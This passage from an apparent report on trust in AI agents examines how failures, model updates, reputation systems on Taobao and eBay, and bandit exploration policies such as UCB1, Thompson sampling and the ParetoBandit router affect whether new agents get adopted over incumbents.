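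In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that the average combined two patterns. After feedback, 67.3% of the estimates didn't change at all, while the rest moved almost as far as Bayes' rule required. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, since some participants may have rounded their answers or not bothered to enter a small change.

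Conspicuous failures can have a larger effect. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which average trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery, then fell to 57.0 after a scripted failure. The failure removed more trust than the success had added. The robot also showed a glad expression when it succeeded, which may have contributed to the rise. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to try the robot again, but after two only 63% were. A new agent might keep its users after one bad invoice but lose many of them after a second.

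There is less evidence on whether an early error damages trust more than a late one. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people made poor decisions about when to rely on a system that had at first overstated its confidence, even after its stated confidence became accurate. The first impressions in those studies came from the system's stated confidence, which isn't the same as a failed first task.

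### When the model changes

An experienced user knows where an agent tends to fail as well as how often, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she still trusts its predictions for them.

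They tested the idea with a game in which players judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept an AI's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted every verdict would earn nothing on average. To make money, a player had to learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. A player who knew this perfectly would average 3.2 cents per object.

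Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Compared with having no update, players did better when the new version failed only on some of the old cases, such as small blue squares, and worse when it made new kinds of error, because they had to learn again where it failed. Under the game's payoffs, accepting every verdict from the improved AI would earn only 1 cent per object, so knowing where the old one failed was worth more than five extra points of accuracy.

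Philosophers call it update opacity when users can't tell what an update has changed or how it affects them. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), users may defer to a new version just because it is the newest, and performance recovers only gradually as they correct their understanding of it. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the concept to changes in the interface, supporting software and oversight procedures.

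A more recent experiment suggests that people tend to assume an update has helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) asked 280 people to correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After a warning that updates can make an agent worse, most participants then compared the old and updated versions side by side and chose one. When the update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. The figure was 72.7% for participants who saw a board on which the two versions differed most.

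The participants had supplied the corrections, so they had a personal reason to expect improvement, and a grid of coloured balls is much simpler than office work. Still, an office that tests an updated agent only on its most familiar invoices could make the same mistake. It would learn more from invoices where the old and new versions disagree.

### Product, maker or version

An updated model can inherit people's trust in its predecessor only if they attach that trust to something both versions share. Biswas and colleagues found that trust in one assistant carries over easily from task to task. A participant who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy began the next, unrelated task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Distrust can also spread between systems. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes 13 earlier experiments, with more than 3,000 people,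 on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered opinions of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered opinions of other humans. Another model's mistakes may therefore reduce people's trust in a new model before it has done any work.

In ordinary conversation, people rarely say which version they mean. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed about 505,000 mentions of AI models on Reddit. Of these, 41.5% named only the maker, 28.8% named the maker and product family, and 7.6% gave the full version. People may leave out a version number for brevity, but anyone who doesn't know which version they used can't keep a separate record for it.

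Claude Code's usage figures suggest the same thing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases. If users had judged each version afresh, turn length would more likely have dipped or jumped at each release, although people switching models at different times could also have smoothed the curve.

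Some users do become attached to one version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points around the GPT-5 release. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai studied 1,482 posts that used the protest's hashtag. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described a personal attachment to it. The posts show that some people had built their working habits around one version and didn't regard its successor as the same thing, but they can't show how common such feelings were because they came from only 381 accounts, all using the hashtag.

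None of these studies varied the maker, product and version separately while measuring reliance. Most plausibly, people attach trust mainly to the product and its maker until an update disrupts their work. If so, they give an updated incumbent much of the trust they had in its predecessor, but judge an equally untested model from an unfamiliar maker by their opinion of AI in general. Those opinions vary a lot from person to person. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation raised a participant's opening estimate of the assistant's accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

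## Evidence that reputation systems favour incumbents

When the invoice office misjudges a newcomer, the newcomer loses one customer. A reputation system shows the same record to everyone, so a newcomer with a thin or unlucky record can lose every customer at once. The system can also help newcomers, because one satisfied customer's report reaches all the others. Economists have measured both effects in online marketplaces such as Taobao and eBay, where the platform logs each sale, price and rating. The sellers there are people rather than AI agents, but buyers face the same choice as the office manager, between a seller with a long record and one with a short record.

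### What a higher grade earned on Taobao

*Reputation Premium and Reputation Management* (Fan, Ju and Xiao, 2016) tracks a random quarter of the sellers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, from March 2010 to April 2011. The sample contains just over a million sellers, after excluding company-run shops, occasional sellers and faulty data. Buyers rate each purchase +1, 0 or −1, and Taobao records +1 if a buyer leaves no rating within 15 days. Taobao adds up each seller's points and shows the total as a grade, which rises from hearts to diamonds to crowns. A seller needs 251 points to earn the first diamond.

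The study's 104,138 established sellers had each made more than 250 sales by the end of its first month. Its 329,169 new sellers appeared later and had each made no more than 30 sales by the end of their own first month. Established sellers took in an average of $5,966 a month, and new sellers $877. Yet about 99.5% of ratings were positive in both groups, so that percentage gave buyers almost no help in choosing between them. The groups differed in their rating totals, which grow with nearly every sale.

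A seller with a high grade may earn more because its goods are better rather than because of the grade. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each seller with itself in other months. They also used only the variation in grades that they could predict from how much the seller had bought on Taobao as a customer. People who spend long hours on the site tend to buy and sell more there, but shoppers have little reason to care how much a seller buys.

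Moving up one reputation grade raised an established Taobao seller's monthly revenue by about 38%, through 26% more sales and 4% more revenue per sale. It lowered a new seller's revenue by about 17%, with about 5% more sales at prices about 3% lower. Fan and colleagues think new sellers were giving up income to build a reputation, which Taobao's sellers call the race for diamonds. Each sale adds a point, and points seem to become more valuable as a seller climbs, so a seller whose grade rises has more reason to cut prices to increase sales.

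The 17% figure is less reliable than it looks, because 5% more sales at 3% lower prices should raise revenue slightly. The difference probably comes from months without a sale, which made up about 9% of new sellers' months. The revenue estimate uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one Chinese cent to each month's revenue. On a logarithmic scale, a month with no sales then counts as an enormous fall. Such months affect the estimate for the number of sales much less, and the price estimate leaves them out.

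To avoid comparing different people, Fan and colleagues also tracked 32,443 sellers from their first appearance in April 2010, as some of them became established. A higher grade had no clear effect on revenue before a seller's first diamond, and the effect was about 13 percentage points higher afterwards. This supports the main claim, that reputation increases revenue more once a seller has a lot of it, but not the claim that each higher grade reduces a newcomer's revenue by 17%.

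Survival differed even more than revenue. A year later, 79% of the established sellers were still in business, compared with 22% of the new ones. Much of this gap is due to selection, since most sellers who were going to give up quickly had done so before they could count as established. Fan and colleagues' estimates don't support their claim that building a reputation made new sellers less likely to survive. The estimated effect of one more grade on a new seller's chance of lasting a year was −23 percentage points, with a standard error of 53, so the true effect could be a large rise or a large fall. For established sellers, the estimate was a gain of 9 points, with a standard error of about 1.

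How much a rating favours incumbents depends on how the platform calculates it. Fan and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on the review site Yelp, which found that a better rating raised revenue for restaurants of all sizes. Yelp's rating is an average, so a restaurant can't improve it just by selling more meals. Under Taobao's rule, the invoice office's incumbent would have 80 points for its 90 successes and 10 failures. A newcomer with ten straight successes would have 10 points, and an agent with 600 successes and 400 failures would top the list with 200. A marketplace for agents that displayed total completed jobs would favour incumbents in the same way, even if every customer rated honestly.

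### Popularity without quality

A running total of sales mostly measures popularity, and being popular can make something more popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an online music market where 14,341 participants could download unfamiliar songs. Only some participants saw what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

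*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which the researchers reversed the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not take hold across the market as a whole.

Competing AI agents of similar quality are like the songs in the middle. If customers see only how many others use each agent, an early lead can last even when the leading agent is no more reliable than its rivals. But an agent's work, unlike a listener's taste in songs, can be checked against a right answer. For example, an accountant can check whether an agent paid the right amount. A platform can publish success rates and the number of tasks behind them, so that customers can judge agents by more than popularity. The music experiments can't show how much customers would use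 that information, because participants had only their own taste to judge quality by.

### The first bad rating

A complaint that would badly hurt a new seller can do little harm to an established one. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, reconstructed the histories of eBay sellers and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and those who left received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average.

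Later complaints arrive faster for at least two possible reasons. A seller who has lost a clean record has less to protect and may take less care, which is how Fan and colleagues interpret the pattern. Buyers may also be more willing to complain once someone else has. A newcomer that gets an unfair first rating but stays careful would attract more complaints only under the second explanation.

*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) examined whether a negative rating leads to more negative ratings by influencing other buyers or by changing how the seller behaves. It used negative ratings that eBay buyers had left by mistake and that later disappeared from the record. Some other buyers had already bought from the same seller when the mistaken rating appeared, but had not yet rated their purchase. The seller could not have treated them worse because of the rating, but their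 ratings were still about 1 percentage point more likely to be negative, compared with a usual rate of 2.6%. Purchases made after the mistaken rating showed a similar rise, which suggests that sellers hardly changed their behaviour.

The mistake hurt sellers with short records most. The chance of another negative rating rose by 4.1 percentage points for sellers with no more than 73 positive ratings, compared with only 0.6 for sellers with more. These estimates come from 187 sellers, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But we would expect this pattern, because one failure changes a short record more than a long one. One more failure would lower the office's estimate for its incumbent by less than a percentage point, while the newcomer's first failure lowered its estimate by 17 points. A buyer who has just seen a newcomer's estimate fall that far has more reason to think her own late parcel is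 part of a pattern, and to report it.

If several offices shared their ratings of a new invoice agent, a mistaken complaint from one could prompt the others to report real but small faults that they would have ignored in an incumbent. Deleting the mistaken complaint would not remove the reports it prompted. The new agent's record would look worse than the incumbent's even if both made the same errors, because more people would have reported the new agent's.

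### Twenty-five sales

Hui, Klein and Stahl also provide the best evidence that a newcomer's disadvantage can be short-lived. They wanted to know how many sales it takes for ratings to distinguish a high-quality seller from a low-quality one. In October 2022 they asked 1,000 Americans who regularly shop online what they expected from eBay sellers. On average, respondents thought that 69% of new sellers are high-quality, and that a purchase goes well 88% of the time with a high-quality seller and 49% of the time with a low-quality one.

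The researchers put these figures into a model of how buyers rate, and chose its remaining values to reproduce the rating patterns of sellers who first listed on eBay in March 2011. They then simulated 10,000 sellers. After 25 sales, when the average seller had about 17 ratings, the record identified the seller's type correctly 95% of the time.

Simulated buyers learn this quickly even though they seldom report bad experiences. A buyer whose opinion of the seller hasn't changed leaves a rating 74% of the time after a good purchase but only 7% of the time after a bad one. Simulated buyers therefore treat a missing rating as a bad sign. They can do this because they see the seller's entire history, including unrated sales, and know exactly how reluctant other buyers are to complain. A real shopper who looks only at the score and the percentage of positive ratings knows much less, because nearly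 all ratings on eBay are positive. Simulated buyers would learn even faster if everyone left a rating, and getting them to report bad purchases as often as good ones would help almost as much.

Buyers' rating habits also help newcomers a little. Among sellers who made at least 86 sales in their first year, buyers were more likely to rate the early sales than the later ones. Hui, Klein and Stahl suggest that people share an experience when it has taught them something, and that buyers learn more by buying from an unknown seller than from a familiar one.

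The result depends heavily on the size of the gap between 88% and 49%. When every outcome is visible, about a dozen sales are enough to tell two such sellers apart with 95% accuracy. The office's comparison showed that it takes hundreds of checked tasks to tell an agent that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. So ratings can quickly identify an agent that fails half the time, but they are slow to show that a good newcomer is better than a good incumbent.

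However informative a record of 25 sales is, a new seller can't build one without making a first sale. A buyer who shares the survey respondents' beliefs expects a purchase from a new seller to go well about 76% of the time, which is the average of 88% for high-quality sellers and 49% for low-quality ones, weighted by how common each type is. She expects 88% from a seller already known to be high-quality. If both sellers charge the same price, buyers who always take the better odds will never buy from the newcomer.

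A discount can break this deadlock when the stakes are low. Suppose an item is worth $20 to a buyer if the purchase goes well and nothing if it goes badly. The newcomer must then charge about $2.40 less than the established seller to make up for the lower odds. Even if it gave that discount on all 25 sales, a good newcomer would lose only $60. But the discount has to grow with what the buyer could lose. If a failed task costs an office $10,000, the same 12-point difference in odds is worth about $1,200 per task. That may well be more than an agent's entire fee, in which case a new agent would be the worse offer even if it worked for free.

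### When discounts weaken the ratings

Discounts can also make the resulting ratings less believable. *Harvesting Ratings* models competition between an established firm of known quality and a newcomer whose quality only the newcomer knows. Two customers arrive one after the other, and the first can leave a rating for the second. The rating reflects value for money, but the second customer can't see what the first paid. A low-quality newcomer can therefore sell very cheaply at first, collect a good rating and charge more later.

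When low-quality newcomers can earn good ratings by charging low prices, high-quality newcomers suffer because buyers discount every newcomer's good ratings. Suppose that half of all newcomers are high-quality and always earn a good first rating. If low-quality newcomers never earn one, a good rating proves quality. If half of them earn one through low prices, a newcomer with a good rating has only a two-thirds chance of being high-quality. A buyer who wants to be 80% sure will then stay with the incumbent whatever the newcomer's first rating is, and a high-quality firm that foresees this may decide not to enter.

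The same model implies that making it easier to leave a rating can backfire. More customers who are pleased with a bargain will bother to rate it, so low-quality newcomers can earn more good ratings by charging low prices. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which paying eBay buyers $1 to leave a rating reduced negative ratings by 22%. That result fits the argument, although a payment could also make buyers more generous for other reasons. The paper suggests showing the price paid beside each rating, so that later customers can tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a low price.

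For AI agents, this is a reason to be wary of reviews written during a free preview or a launch discount. Price has less effect on a log of correct and incorrect results, since whether an invoice matches its purchase order doesn't depend on what the office paid to have it checked. But price can still bias the log if staff decide what counts as an error, because they may overlook a mistake by a free agent that they would report in an expensive one.

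### Why long histories can keep firms out

*Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) models a firm's decision whether to enter the market, which the work discussed so far takes as given. Each firm is either high-quality or low-quality, and at first nobody knows which, including the firm itself. A firm pays a fixed cost to enter, charges a fixed price and can serve only a limited number of customers. Its rating is the probability that it is high-quality, given its reviews so far. Customers choose by rating, knowing that the best-rated firms may have no room for them.

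If the platform publishes every review, the market settles on a cut-off rating. Firms above it sell all they can, and firms below it sell nothing to customers who look at ratings. A firm below the cut-off gets reviews only from the few customers who choose at random, so its rating changes slowly.

Publishing every review brings new reviews fastest to firms above the cut-off and slowest to those below it, which is the opposite of what would encourage firms to enter. A firm below the cut-off has nothing to lose from another review and might gain as many customers as it can serve, so it wants reviews to come quickly. A firm above the cut-off already sells all it can, so further reviews could only lose it customers. The long wait for customers makes entry less profitable, so fewer firms attempt it, and customers have to accept lower-rated firms in order to be served.

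Vellodi considers rating policies that publish all, some or none of a firm's new reviews, depending on its current rating. The best of these for customers publishes every review until the firm reaches a certain rating, and none after that. He calls this tenure. A firm with tenure keeps its rating and customers for as long as it stays in business, and that prospect draws more firms into the market.

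Some low-quality firms will get tenure. Suppose a new firm has a 50% chance of being high-quality and gets tenure when its rating reaches 80%. Because the rating is a properly calculated probability, its expected future value equals its present value, so the average final rating must be 50%. If no firm closes early, every firm ends either at 80% or near zero. The share *x* that reaches tenure must therefore satisfy 0.8*x* = 0.5, which makes *x* 62.5%. One in five of those tenured firms is low-quality, and no later review will reveal it. In Vellodi's model, customers gain more from the additional firms than they lose from these mistakes.

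Three of the model's assumptions fit AI agents badly. The first is that prices are fixed. When Vellodi lets them vary, a poorly rated firm can attract customers by charging less, and publishing every review becomes the best policy again. The second is that good firms fill up, which is why customers gain from new entrants. One good AI model can serve a very large number of offices at once. The third is that a firm's quality never changes, whereas an agent's can change overnight with an update. A platform that stopped collecting reviews of established agents would miss the failures users most need to hear about. Vellodi's account of why newcomers stay away is more useful for AI agents than his remedy. A developer deciding whether to build an agent for invoices has to consider both how good it will be and how long it will take to get its first customers.

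### A stricter badge on eBay

Many platforms condense a seller's long record into a badge. eBay gave a Powerseller badge to sellers with steady sales, at least 98% positive feedback and high scores for service. In September 2009 it replaced this with a Top Rated Seller badge, which also required at least 100 sales totalling $3,000 over the past year, and very few low scores or disputes. The share of sellers with a badge fell from around 10% to about 4%. Those who qualified received a 20% discount on eBay's sales fees and a higher position in search results.

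Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) argue in *Certification, Reputation and Entry* that making a badge harder to get can help newcomers, even though they start without one. When a badge is easy to get, nearly every decent established seller has one, so buyers assume that a seller without one is low quality. Buyers think less badly of newcomers without a badge if many decent established sellers lack it too. The best newcomers also benefit because the stricter badge will be worth more when they earn it. Middling newcomers lose out because they could have earned the old badge but would struggle to earn the new one. The theory therefore predicts more entrants of very high and very low quality, and fewer in between.

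To test this, the researchers compared how entry changed in product categories that eBay's new requirements affected heavily and in those they affected lightly. The same requirements applied to about 400 categories, but fewer than 10% of the previous month's badge holders would have lost the badge under them in some categories, and as many as half in others.

Entry rose more in categories where more sellers lost the badge, but the effect faded within a year. In the first three months, a category with a 10% larger fall in badged sellers gained about 1.2% more entrants in the paper's regressions, though its introduction gives 3%. The effect was about half as large over six months, and indistinguishable from zero in months seven to twelve. The monthly number of entrants rose by about 25% in the most affected fifth of categories, with no obvious change in the least affected fifth.

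The improvement in entrants' quality lasted longer. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues measured quality as the share of sales that ended in a positive rating, so a sale with no rating counted against the seller. A 10% larger fall in badged sellers raised this measure by about 0.6% among entrants in the first three months, and by about 0.4% in months seven to twelve. These figures cover only entrants who were still selling in their second year, which leaves out those who failed quickly. As the theory predicted, larger shares of entrants came from the top and bottom fifths of the quality range.

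Incumbents who kept a badge throughout also gained market share, while those who lost theirs received lower prices relative to other sellers. Service clearly improved only among incumbents who lost the badge and won it back within three months. A later version of the study, *Raising the Bar* (2019), estimates that buyers gained about 2% overall. It also reports that eBay changed its search ranking and selling procedures at the same time as the badge, but the results were similar after adjusting for these changes.

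The same question arises in public procurement, where contracts are much larger. According to Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, American senators and the European Union have worried that choosing contractors by past performance keeps out new and small firms. An American government audit of dozens of procurement decisions was inconclusive.

An office that keeps a list of approved agents is in a similar position to eBay. If the list includes nearly every established agent, staff will take a newcomer's absence from it as a warning. If it includes only the few agents that have passed a demanding test, staff can infer little from a newcomer's absence and have less reason to refuse it some low-stakes work. The eBay results suggest that making the list more selective would help newcomers only modestly, and perhaps for only a few months.

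### Models, makers and the cost of switching

About 85% of the entrants in the eBay study already sold on eBay and were entering another category, and only 15% were new to the site. The results were similar for each group separately. According to the 2019 version, however, the more affected categories attracted significantly more entrants who already held a badge in another category. A seller with a badge for cameras who starts selling lamps has no record with lamps, but buyers can look up the seller's record with cameras.

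New AI models often arrive in the same way. The 14 flagship models counted earlier came from two companies that already had customers, contracts and a reputation. The rapid turnover on Vercel's platform shows that old models are not entrenched there, but their makers still could be. If every customer switched to a newer model from the same company, models would turn over rapidly, but no company would gain or lose customers. Measuring whether the market is open to newcomers therefore requires counting moves between companies separately from upgrades.

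A customer may also stay with an incumbent for reasons unrelated to its record. An eBay buyer can try a different seller for the price of one purchase, so the eBay and Taobao studies mostly measure reputation. Replacing the model inside a working application takes much more effort, usually weeks of extra engineering in Marshall's survey.

Suppose the invoice office knows that the newcomer succeeds 95% of the time and the incumbent 90%, and that each error costs $20 to fix. Switching saves an average of $1 per invoice, so if the switch takes $5,000 of engineering, the office needs 5,000 invoices to recover the cost. If it expects to process fewer than that before it next replaces its agent, it should keep the incumbent, even though the newcomer is better. To justify switching, the office would need a cheaper way to switch rather than more evidence about the newcomer.

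New projects help to distinguish the two causes because they have no existing agent to replace. If a company compares prices and still chooses the incumbent's maker for a new project, the likelier reason is the maker's reputation or the staff's familiarity with it. If the company chooses newcomers for new projects but keeps the incumbent in its old applications, the cost of switching probably explains most of the incumbent's advantage.

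## Exploration policies that keep testing newcomers

To prevent lock-out, the invoice office has to give some tasks to agents that don't currently look best. An exploration policy is a rule for deciding when to do this. Some of those tasks will go to worse agents, so a good policy also limits the resulting harm to the office's work.

Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, plays one at a time, and sees only what that machine pays. In the office, the two agents are the machines, with a reward of 1 for a correct invoice and 0 for an error.

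### Regret

Researchers compare bandit algorithms by their regret, which is the number of successes the chooser can expect to lose by not using the best agent from the start:

regret after *T* tasks = *T* × (best agent's true success rate) − (expected successes in those *T* tasks)

If the newcomer's true success rate is 95% and the office stays with its 90% incumbent, the regret is 50 after 1,000 invoices and 100 after 2,000, and it keeps growing at that rate. With the best algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 1,000 invoices to 2,000 increases it by about 10%. In their 2023 paper, Banihashem and colleagues note that no algorithm can do much better. Regret is larger when the agents are closer in quality because it takes longer to tell them apart, even though each wrong choice adds less to it.

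Always choosing the agent with the highest estimate produces the steady kind of loss whenever it locks out the better agent. In one version of the earlier two-option example, from the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this happens one time in four. The textbook advises against ever using a few results to rule out an option that might be the best.

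Banihashem and colleagues prove that while an initial trial is too short to separate two options reliably, the chance of permanently dropping the better one falls no faster than one over the square root of the trial's length. Making the trial four times as long may therefore only halve the risk.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that following the best estimate can still work well when there are very many options. The chooser drops each option that disappoints and tries another, and so explores without planning to. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies exactly when the policy succeeds in problems where results on one option can also provide information about others. For example, it succeeds with two options if the chooser knows the sum of their success rates. An office with a hundred similar agents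 to choose from might therefore do well without planning any trials, but a particular newcomer could still lose all its work after getting one invoice wrong.

### Three ways to explore

The simplest exploration policy is epsilon-greedy. Before each task, the chooser picks an agent at random with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise picks the agent with the highest estimate. If the office sets *ε* to 10%, the newcomer gets half of the random picks, or one invoice in 20. After its initial failure, it needs sixteen straight successes to overtake the incumbent, which would take about 320 invoices at that rate. Epsilon-greedy also never stops exploring. If the newcomer's true success rate were only 70%, the office would make one extra error in every 100 invoices for as long as it kept the policy.

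UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound, gives each agent the benefit of the doubt according to how little the chooser knows about it. The rule tries every agent once, then gives each task to the agent with the highest score:

score = *s*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *s* is the number of tasks the agent has succeeded at, *n* is the number it has done, and *t* is the total done by all agents. The first term is the agent's success rate, and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the agent does more tasks. After 101 invoices, the incumbent's score is 0.9 + √(9.23/100), or about 1.2. The newcomer's is 0 + √(9.23/1), or about 3.0, so it gets the next invoice even though it failed its only one so far.

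If the newcomer succeeded on 95% of its invoices, UCB1 would then give it about 140 before returning to the incumbent. If it succeeded on 70%, it would get about 38, and the office would make seven or eight more errors than if it had used the incumbent. If it failed on every invoice, it would get seven.

The logarithm in the bonus prevents permanent lock-out. While an agent sits idle, *n* stays the same but *t* grows, so its bonus slowly rises until the agent gets another try. Banihashem and colleagues show that if the numerator of the bonus doesn't grow with the number of tasks, there is still a constant chance that the better option permanently drops out of use.

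Thompson sampling explores at random but makes promising agents more likely to get work. It uses the Beta distributions from the earlier calculations, which describe how plausible each success rate is for a given agent. Before every task, the chooser draws one random success rate from each agent's distribution, gives the task to the agent with the highest draw, and updates that agent's distribution with the result. Each agent's chance of getting the task equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it has the highest success rate.

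Under the flat prior, an untried newcomer is equally likely to draw any rate, so it beats an incumbent's draw of *y* with probability 1 − *y*. Averaged over the incumbent's distribution, this probability is 11/102, or about 11%. After one failure, the newcomer's chance of beating *y* falls to (1 − *y*)², which averages (11 × 12)/(102 × 103), or about 1.3%, so it would wait about 80 invoices, on average, for its second try.

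The table gives the newcomer's chance of getting the next invoice under each policy.

| Policy | Untried | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy (*ε* = 10%) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 11% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

UCB1 and Thompson sampling both have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks, yet they treat this newcomer very differently. The guarantee concerns the long run, which an office that handles a few hundred invoices between model releases may never reach. UCB1 suits an office that can tolerate some errors now to find a better agent soon. Thompson sampling leads to fewer errors when the newcomer is bad, but under the flat prior it is slow to try a newcomer again after an unlucky start. The choice of prior matters a lot, because under the insurers' prior, in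 which invoice agents as a class succeed 85% of the time, the newcomer would still get about one invoice in five after its failure.

### Different agents for different requests

These rules treat all invoices alike, but the incumbent got 78 of 80 simple invoices right and only 12 of 20 with missing order numbers. A contextual bandit uses a description of each task to choose an agent. If the office ran Thompson sampling separately on the two kinds of invoice, an untried newcomer would get about 4% of the simple ones and 41% of those with missing order numbers. Most of its trials would then be on the kind the incumbent more often gets wrong, so the office would risk less by trying the newcomer and could gain more if it proved better.

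Routers need finer distinctions than two categories. Many use a method called LinUCB. The router turns each request into a list of numbers, *x*, that captures its topic, length and wording. For each model it learns a list of weights, *θ*, that predicts the quality of the model's answer from those numbers. It then scores each model by

*θ* · *x* + *α*√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*)

The first term is the predicted quality, and the second is an exploration bonus. The constant *α* sets how much the router explores. The matrix *A* summarises the requests the model has already handled, so the bonus is larger for a request unlike those. A model with thousands of coding results can therefore still get a large bonus on a legal question.

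A router that learns this way needs a score for the answer it gets but not for the answers other models would have given. Many other routers learn from data in which every model has answered every request. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router that saw only the chosen model's score and cost. On tests it averaged 73.6%, compared with 65.4% for the better of two routers trained on every model's answers. But the router explores only during training. In service, it always picks the model it rates highest from a fixed list, so a newly released model can't get a first request until someone adds it to the list and retrains the router.

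### Twenty forced trials in ParetoBandit

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how a newcomer fares in a router that keeps exploring. The router, also called ParetoBandit, is open source and based on LinUCB. It subtracts a cost penalty from each model's score and increases the penalty whenever recent spending exceeds the operator's limit.

Taberner-Miller collected 11,983 prompts from nine public tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro each answered every prompt. Gemini cost about 530 times as much per request as Llama. A fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer between 0 and 1 for its reasoning, its clarity and how well it followed instructions. Taberner-Miller then gave the router the 1,824 prompts set aside for testing, one at a time, and revealed only the score of the model it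 chose. Each experiment ran 20 times with different random seeds.

After ParetoBandit had learned about the three models, Taberner-Miller added a fourth, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no data on its performance. The router sent it 20 requests regardless of its score, then chose among all four models by score. The forced trials were a precaution, because ParetoBandit's exploration bonus is very small and may not be enough to get a new model its first request when the existing models have long records.

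When the newcomer was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs (20 seeds at each of four spending limits). The newcomer settled at about 10% of requests under a loose limit and about 4% under a tight one, because the router used it only where it offered the best balance of quality and cost. When the newcomer was good but expensive, the router mostly avoided it under a tight limit. When it was cheap but bad, the router rejected it in every run. Exploration took up about 1% of requests after the newcomer joined.

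That 1% depends on volume. Twenty trials are a tiny share of the work for a service with thousands of requests a day, but they would be 3% of the roughly 600 invoices the office checks each year. Twenty trials also reliably distinguish agents only when their accuracy differs widely. An agent that is right 70% of the time has less than a 4% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 invoices right. But an agent that is right 90% of the time has a 39% chance of getting at least 19 right, compared with 74% for one that is right 95% of the time, so the office could easily confuse those two. ParetoBandit handles this by continuing to learn after the forced trials.

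Taberner-Miller also measured how much quality the router loses when it starts with no data on any model. Over the 1,824 test prompts with no spending limit, its regret was 87 points, compared with 146.5 for choosing at random. Loading historical results beforehand reduced the router's regret to 55.

These results come from a replay in which scores arrived immediately and never varied. In a live service, users may take hours to report a problem or never report it, and the mix of requests changes. Taberner-Miller, an independent researcher who tested her own software, lists these as limitations. The AI judge is another weak point. Two other AI judges ranked the three original models in the same order, and the learning method also beat random choice when it used their scores. But on individual prompts, each chose the same best answer as DeepSeek-R1 only about half the time. Most of the disagreements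 were over answers of similar quality, where a wrong choice matters little. The experiment shows that the router can quickly find a model that its judge scores highly, but the usefulness of this depends on the judge's accuracy, and nobody compared the scores with human judgments.

### Forgetting old results

UCB1 and Thompson sampling assume that an agent's success rate never changes. If a developer quietly makes a model worse, thousands of old successes can hide the decline for a long time. ParetoBandit therefore uses a forgetting factor of 0.997, so old results lose 0.3% of their weight with every new request. A result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and about 5% after 1,000.

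Forgetting also gives rejected models another chance, because as a model's old results fade, the router's estimate of its performance becomes less certain and the model's exploration bonus grows. ParetoBandit increases the bonus further the longer a model goes unused, up to about 14 times its normal size. A newcomer that did badly in its first 20 trials can therefore return, unless the cost penalty outweighs the bonus.

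To test forgetting, Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral-Large's average score from about 0.92 to 0.75 partway through a run but kept its price the same, so the router could detect the change only from the scores. Under a moderate spending limit, the router reduced the model's share of requests from 71% to 50%. This was slow, given that Llama averaged 0.79 at about a twentieth of the price. Some of the requests in that 50% were probably sent before the router detected the decline, and the weakened model may still have been the better choice for the hardest prompts.

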